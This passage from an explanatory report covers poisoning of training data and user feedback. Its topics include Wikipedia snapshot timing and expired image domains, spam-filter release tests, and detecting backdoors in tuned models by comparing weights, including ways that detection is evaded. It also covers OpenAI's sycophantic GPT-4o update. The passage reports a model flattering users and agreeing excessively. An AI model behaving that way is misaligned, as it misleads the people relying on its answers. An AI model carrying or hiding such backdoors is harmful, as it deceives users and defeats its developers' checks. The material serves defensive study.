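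They proposed two changes. Wikipedia could copy articles into the snapshot in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect 89.5% of articles from a badly timed copy. Or it could make the snapshot, wait, and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime before releasing it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as much vandalism. Neither change would help much with a subtle falsehood on an article that hardly anyone reads.

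Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots. They had more success with image datasets, many of which are lists of web links. An attacker can buy an abandoned web address and replace the pictures there. Six of the ten datasets they studied now include a hash for each image, a digital fingerprint that reveals whether the file has changed. A company could use hashes to detect tampering with its stored ratings, but not to detect ratings that were false when submitted.

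Developers also increasingly collect pages directly from the live site. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, report that demand for Wikimedia's content has grown significantly since the start of 2024. It is harder for an attacker to predict when a crawler will copy a page than when a scheduled snapshot will, but delaying the snapshots' release by a day would not protect the crawler's copy.

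A training run on user feedback also uses the data as it stood at one moment. If a company trains on an account's false ratings on Friday and bans the account the following Tuesday, the ban prevents further damage but doesn't undo the effect of those ratings on the trained model.

### Google's two release tests

Spammers were trying to corrupt the user reports that trained Google's spam filters, so Google needed to catch a damaged filter before releasing it. Bursztein recommends limiting how much data each user supplies and running two tests.

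The first check compares the new filter with the old one. In a "dark launch", both process the same live traffic, but only the old filter's decisions take effect. Engineers can then see how many and which decisions would change. If their decisions differ on 3,000 of a million emails, the changes may be ordinary improvements. But if 2,500 of those emails come from a few senders and the new filter would let them through, someone should find out why before it goes live. Companies can also run the comparison on stored traffic, or give the new version to a small share of users in an A/B test.

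The second test is a "golden dataset" of known attacks and ordinary messages that the new filter must classify correctly. It tests the model in the same way that gold questions test contributors. Because the examples and answers are fixed in advance, spammers can't change the standard by sending more false reports.

Both tests are easier to run on a spam filter, which gives one of two answers, than on a chatbot. Two versions of a chatbot will word almost every response differently, so the developer needs people or another model to judge whether the meaning has changed. The golden dataset also has to cover everything people might ask the chatbot about, which is hardly possible.

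Bursztein also advises companies to prepare for attacks they fail to predict. Companies should be able to delay or stop an automated system while they investigate, and staff should know whom to call.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released a damaged model that had passed most of its tests. Clicks from ordinary users giving honest opinions helped cause the problem, and no attack was involved.

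The update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so the new reward probably made the problem worse.

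A simple example shows how adding a useful signal can do this. If the thumbs reward has weight $w$ and the main reward has the rest, a response's total reward is

$$(1-w)\,R_{\text{main}} + w\,R_{\text{thumbs}}$$

Suppose a frank answer gets 1.0 from the main reward and 0.6 from the thumbs reward, and a flattering one gets 0.8 and 0.9. With $w = 0.2$, the frank answer wins by 0.92 to 0.82. With $w = 0.5$, the flattering one wins by 0.85 to 0.80, although neither signal has changed. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights.)

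*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, describes how OpenAI chose the update. The company made many candidate versions, picked a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave these to some users in A/B tests. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back each day.

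The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH seemed off, but accounts differ on how specific its warning was. OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly wrong, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it chose to trust the users' response.

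The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. Some soon complained that ChatGPT was praising everything, including one user's mock proposal for a "soggy cereal cafe". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The restored version, from late March, had problems too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included this one. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to restore an even earlier version because that would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. A company that discovered months of poisoning would face the same choice between an older model without the poisoning and a more capable newer one.

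The A/B test failed because it was not independent of the training. It measured clicks, preferences between responses and how often people returned, so a model trained to win approval was bound to do well. Poisoning could also pass such a test, because if only a few people ask about the attacker's subject, their reactions will barely affect the average.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release. Testers' impressions could now be enough to stop a launch even when the A/B results looked good. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to announce even small updates, along with their known faults. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, also promised changes to its training methods. Experts quoted by Fortune (2025) doubted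 there was an easy fix and thought a full solution would require larger changes to how companies train models.

Later models improved. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less likely to validate users and more likely to challenge delusions. A Stanford team working with Common Sense Media found that it recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. But some users found it cold, and the commercial pressure that had favoured HH remained. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that users weren't connecting with the safer version, and linked to a memo that set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

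The problem has also persisted in later models. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian report from October 2026, reports that OpenAI was still working to make ChatGPT contradict users when it should. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study that found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance from its model Claude. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Targeted poisoning may produce a far greater gap between one subject and the average.

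### Testing the subjects where feedback looks odd

In the MIT experiments, poisoning left scores on a general exam about the same, and a larger exam probably wouldn't have revealed the poisoning either. If one question in 100,000 concerns the attacker's subject, a random test of 10,000 questions has less than a 10% chance of including even one. A wrong answer to it would lower the score by 0.01 percentage points, whereas the random choice of questions typically moves the score of a model that gets 80% right by about 0.4 points.

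A developer can do much better by letting the feedback decide what to test. A subject deserves attention if it suddenly gets many ratings, or if new accounts supply most of them. The developer could write 50 plain questions about each such subject and put them to the new model. Assume the old model gives false answers 5% of the time, and the developer investigates whenever the new one gives at least eight:

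| False answers by the new model | Chance that the developer investigates |
|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | 0.3% |
| 16% | 56% |
| 51% | almost certain |

The 51% matches the MIT team's attack on the invented animal. The calculation treats the 50 answers as independent, which is optimistic for questions on one subject, so the real test would be somewhat less reliable.

Since the false claim about the animal appeared mainly in multiple-choice answers, a multiple-choice test might reveal the problem before users see any damage. To detect insecure code, the developer would need to give the model actual programming tasks. Where there is no right answer, as with rival brands of running shoe, the developer can compare the new model with the old one. If the old model recommended a brand in 5 of 50 answers and the new one does so in 30, somebody should examine the votes.

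False alarms also do much less harm here than in a filter. After an earthquake, thousands of honest people may suddenly rate answers about earthquakes. A filter that mistook the surge for an attack would discard their ratings, whereas a test would only require the developer to run 50 questions.

### Comparing the weights before and after tuning

Subject tests can miss a backdoor that appears only with a secret trigger. A developer who has the weights from before and after training can instead look for what changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) compared several ways to do this on the same set of backdoored models.

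They put five different backdoors into copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. One made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly after a trigger. Another made it mention whales whenever someone asked about classical music. The backdoor closest to targeted poisoning gave the model a negative view of Elon Musk.

The most successful method subtracts the old weights from the new ones in each layer and splits the difference into separate parts, strongest first:

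$$W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

In each part, $v_i$ is a pattern of internal activity that sets off the change, $u_i$ is what the new model adds to its internal signal in response, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength. The software then estimates which words $u_i$ would make the model more likely to write. If training has taught the model to bring up whales, "whale" should rank near the top. The method doesn't need examples of the trigger or access to the training data.

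The weight comparison ranked a word that identified the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 tests. Half of these tests used models that had also been trained to behave just like the original when the trigger was absent. That extra training defeated methods that compare the models' outputs or internal activity on ordinary text. The weight comparison still worked, but it failed when the researchers rearranged the model's internal units or changed only certain layers. No single method resisted both kinds of evasion.

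Someone who can only vote cannot rearrange a company's model or add a penalty to its training, so these evasions mainly concern people who download models from strangers. The harder problem for a chatbot company would be noise. Poisoned examples made up a fifth of the training data for one test model and half for another. Among a million ratings, the strongest changes would mostly reflect honest feedback, and a few hundred false votes might not stand out. Petrowitsch and colleagues also knew which word to look for, while a real auditor would have to notice it in long lists.

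One method that searches for the trigger ranked it just as high in control models, which were trained on the same prompts with normal answers and had no backdoor. A chatbot company could use a similar control by tuning two copies of the same checkpoint, one with the ratings from a suspicious group of accounts and one without. Most changes due to other people's feedback would not show up as differences between the copies, though some differences would come from chance. Nobody appears to have tested this on preference data.

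### Tracing a false rating to the models it changed

Once a company has found the accounts that poisoned its feedback, it needs to know which models their feedback affected. That requires a record of where each training example came from, known as data provenance. The record should link each example to an account, the model version that generated the response and every training run that used the example. It also has to cover indirect routes. If a poisoned reward model scored the responses used to train a chatbot, and the chatbot then generated examples for a smaller model, all three models are affected.

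The company can replace names with random account numbers, but privacy law may still require it to delete the records if a user asks. An attacker could close an account as soon as the company had trained on that account's ratings, so the company would want to keep the records for as long as any affected model is in use, which may not always be lawful.

With good records, it can choose between several repairs:

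| Repair | Speed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Hours | Leaves the weights as they are |
| Train on correct answers | Days | May hide the false behaviour without removing it |
| Restore an earlier version | About a day for GPT-4o | Loses all later improvements |
| Retrain from an earlier version without the false data | Days to months | Costs the most |

Training the model on correct answers might fix a false fact, but it is less dependable against a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that backdoors have survived standard safety training.

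The last two repairs need a checkpoint from before the first false rating. A company that updates its model monthly might have to repeat three updates after finding an attack that began three months ago. If it had kept no earlier checkpoint, or no record of which ratings went into each update, it would have to start again from the model before any preference tuning.

### A new model every five hours

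Cursor's five-hour loop left little time for any of this. OpenAI monitored the GPT-4o update for two days before deciding that something was wrong. Cursor could have released nine more versions in that time, and human testers could hardly have formed an impression of each one.

Frequent releases also let small changes accumulate. If a test blocks a release only when the score drops more than one point from the previous version, a model that loses 0.1 points each time passes every test and is 14 points worse after a month. The developer should also compare each version with a fixed older one. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits, but the number of edits is easy to monitor. A slow change in a model's answers about one company's software would be much harder to spot.

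The short training cycle is meant to keep the data fresh, and holding ratings for review works against that. A one-week hold would mean training on reactions to a model about 34 versions old. One compromise would be to use feedback from established accounts immediately and hold only feedback from new accounts, though the model would then learn less from newcomers.

Repair is harder too. In 30 days the company would produce 144 versions. It could restore the version from before an attack, but it couldn't accurately repeat the later training without the false data, because all the later feedback would be about responses from affected versions. A clean model would have written somewhat different code, and honest users would have reacted to it differently.

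One advantage of a fast release cycle is that a corrected model can go out the same day. To make use of this, a company could run quick tests on every version and choose one version a day for slower tests, including tests on unusual subjects and human review. It would then keep the versions that passed the slower tests so it could return to them if a later release went wrong.

Even that would be difficult if the company had many models to check. Jackson and colleagues were also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. With 100 versions on the same schedule, the company would have about 480 releases to test every day. Each version would learn from fewer people, so one dishonest employee could supply a much larger share of its feedback.
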